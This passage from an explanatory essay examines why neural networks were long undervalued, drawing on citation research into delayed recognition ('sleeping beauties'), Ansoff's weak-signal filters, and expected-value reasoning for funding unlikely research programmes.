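That is almost three times the starting figure but still far from likely. Three cases are far too few to measure the false-alarm rate. One in three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 90%, which would put the probability between 84% and 6%. These three are also famous failures, and a proper estimate would need a list of methods drawn up in advance, including ones now forgotten.

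A lead that grows with data is the only sign that separates neural networks from all three failures. It is also the hardest sign to observe, because someone has to collect the larger data set first. Supporters' confidence was not a useful sign. Hinton told VentureBeat (2022) that "a bunch of us were convinced this had to be the future", but Koza and the builders of expert systems were also convinced of their own methods.

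### What is known about delayed recognition

Researchers who study citations call a paper that goes unnoticed for years and then becomes popular a "sleeping beauty". Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, measured how common such papers are among 22 million publications. They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year, $c_0$, to those in its best year, $t_m$, and add up how far the paper fell short of the line in each year between:

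$$B = \sum_{t=0}^{t_m} \frac{\ell_t - c_t}{\max(1, c_t)}$$

Here $c_t$ is the number of citations in year $t$ and $\ell_t$ is the height of the line in that year. If a paper has no citations for four years and then eight in the next, the line runs 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and the shortfalls add up to 12. A paper whose citations followed the line would score zero. The highest score, 11,600, belongs to a 1906 paper on adsorption that had few citations until they rose sharply in 2002. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis, now a standard way of simplifying data, went just as long with few citations.

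Scores for delayed recognition run smoothly from ordinary papers to extreme ones, so Ke and colleagues concluded that it is not a rare exception. They also found that for about 80% of the thousand or so most extreme cases, at least three quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. ImageNet and graphics cards also came from outside the neural network groups, which fits the pattern. *The Emergence of Emerging Technologies* suggests that apparent revolutions in technology, such as wireless communication and the internet, usually happen when people apply an existing technology in a new domain. AlexNet was a design for reading characters, applied to photographs and run on hardware built for games.

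The citation data do not show that a neglected idea has a good chance of waking. A paper that never wakes has no later citation peak to compare with its early years, so it gets a low score and looks like an ordinary paper. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (van Raan, 2015) summarises van Raan's earlier finding that the chance of waking after a deep sleep falls steeply as the sleep gets longer. The length of a lighter sleep matters less.

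Neural networks stayed in use during the ten years they were out of fashion at NIPS. Document researchers used them throughout, and SVM researchers compared their own scores with LeNet's. Those years were therefore weaker evidence against networks than ten years of neglect would have been. This also limits how far research on delayed recognition applies, because most papers on networks had readers. Those readers doubted how far the method would go, which citation counts do not measure.

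Two other studies come closer to what happened with neural networks. *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents* (2016), also by van Raan, reports that more than half of the sleeping beauties in physics, chemistry, engineering and computer science concerned applications, and looks for them in patents. Practical use can come before scientific interest, as it did with the check reader. *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) classifies 1,196 pairs of papers that researchers began to cite together only after a long delay. Such a pair can mark when somebody combined two old ideas.

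### Weak signals and who filters them

Business strategists have studied a similar problem since the oil crisis of 1973. Ansoff (1975), in *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals*, noted that most of the firms surprised by the crisis had modern forecasting and planning systems. He used the term "weak signal" for early, incomplete information about a major change.

Van Veen and Ortt (2021), in *Unifying weak signals definitions to improve construct understanding*, compared 68 definitions of "weak signal" and concluded that a signal is weak when it lies far from what the observer already knows and believes. So the same event can be a strong signal to one person and a weak one to another. The French handwriting result of 2009 was a strong signal to A2iA, which sold handwriting software and soon changed its method, but it meant little to a vision researcher, who had no familiar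 score to compare it with.

Ansoff described three filters between a signal and a decision, which Ilmola and Kuusi (2006), in *Filters of weak signals hinder foresight*, summarise. Each has a counterpart in the history of neural networks:

- **Surveillance** covers where people look. Few generalists followed the contests at document conferences.
- **Mentality** covers what people's existing beliefs allow them to take seriously. Most generalists knew about the digit readers and thought them narrow.
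- **Power** covers what threatens the people in charge. Some reviewers of vision papers had built their careers on designing features.

Wider filters also let in more noise. In 2005, a conference that accepted every method with a few early wins would have filled its programme with false alarms. Ilmola and Kuusi also propose that group discussion examines each signal more thoroughly but lets fewer kinds through. If they are right, a reviewing committee is poorly suited to spotting a reversal early, even if its members are fair.

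### Betting on something unlikely

Ansoff's planning method matches the response to a weak signal to the quality of the information. A firm that only senses a change should watch it closely, and one that knows the source of the change can begin taking small, reversible steps. This separates predicting whether something will succeed from deciding whether to work on it, which the argument over neural networks often failed to do. Someone could think in 2004 that networks would probably never dominate and still want a few groups to work on them.

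A research programme is worth funding if its chance of success times the value of success exceeds its cost. If discovering early that networks could learn vision tasks was worth a hundred times the cost of a programme, any chance above 1% justified the funding, so even the cautious observer's 5% in 2004 was enough. The first few groups working on a neglected method also matter more than the hundredth group working on a popular one, because without them nobody would find out whether the neglected method works.

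However, in 2004 the money would have been better spent on labelling photographs than on another network group. No large labelled set existed, so the group would mostly have repeated earlier defeats on small ones. After 2009 the data existed, and the decisive experiment needed only a few graphics cards and a student's time. Understanding AI quotes Hinton's story that in 2009 he told a thousand machine learning researchers to buy Nvidia's cards, then asked Nvidia for a free one, but the company refused. The experiment was cheap enough to be worth trying even if success seemed very unlikely, and the field's failure to try it is the strongest criticism of its conduct.

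Shankar, Bettenmann and Giones (2023), in *Building Hyper-Awareness*, find that many organisations scan for weak signals but most dismiss them as anomalies, mainly because they are poor at amplifying them. In research, amplifying a signal could mean running an inexpensive trial that would make a real effect larger. For example, researchers could have trained both methods on increasing amounts of data, using digits in 1998 or photographs in 2010.

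Some funders, such as the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research and DARPA, did support neural networks when most others did not. Much of the remaining work depended on individuals willing to study something unpopular, and a 1990 survey gives some idea of who they were. *The Role of Students in Pioneering New Fields of Science and Technology* (Rappa and Debackere, 1991) uses answers from 720 neural network researchers to compare those who joined before the field became respectable with those who came later. The early ones cared more about the subject's intellectual interest and less about funding, the views of leading researchers or recognition from peers. Among academics, nearly 70% of the early group had started as students, compared with about 54% of the later group.

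Rappa and Debackere suggest that students have less to lose from a failed idea, since they have no reputation to protect and little need yet to win grants. The survey could only reach people whose field had survived, so it did not count equally independent students who spent their doctorates on ideas that went nowhere. Rappa and Debackere also note that students often let their supervisors choose the topic, though LeCun's students, according to Hinton, turned down ImageNet.
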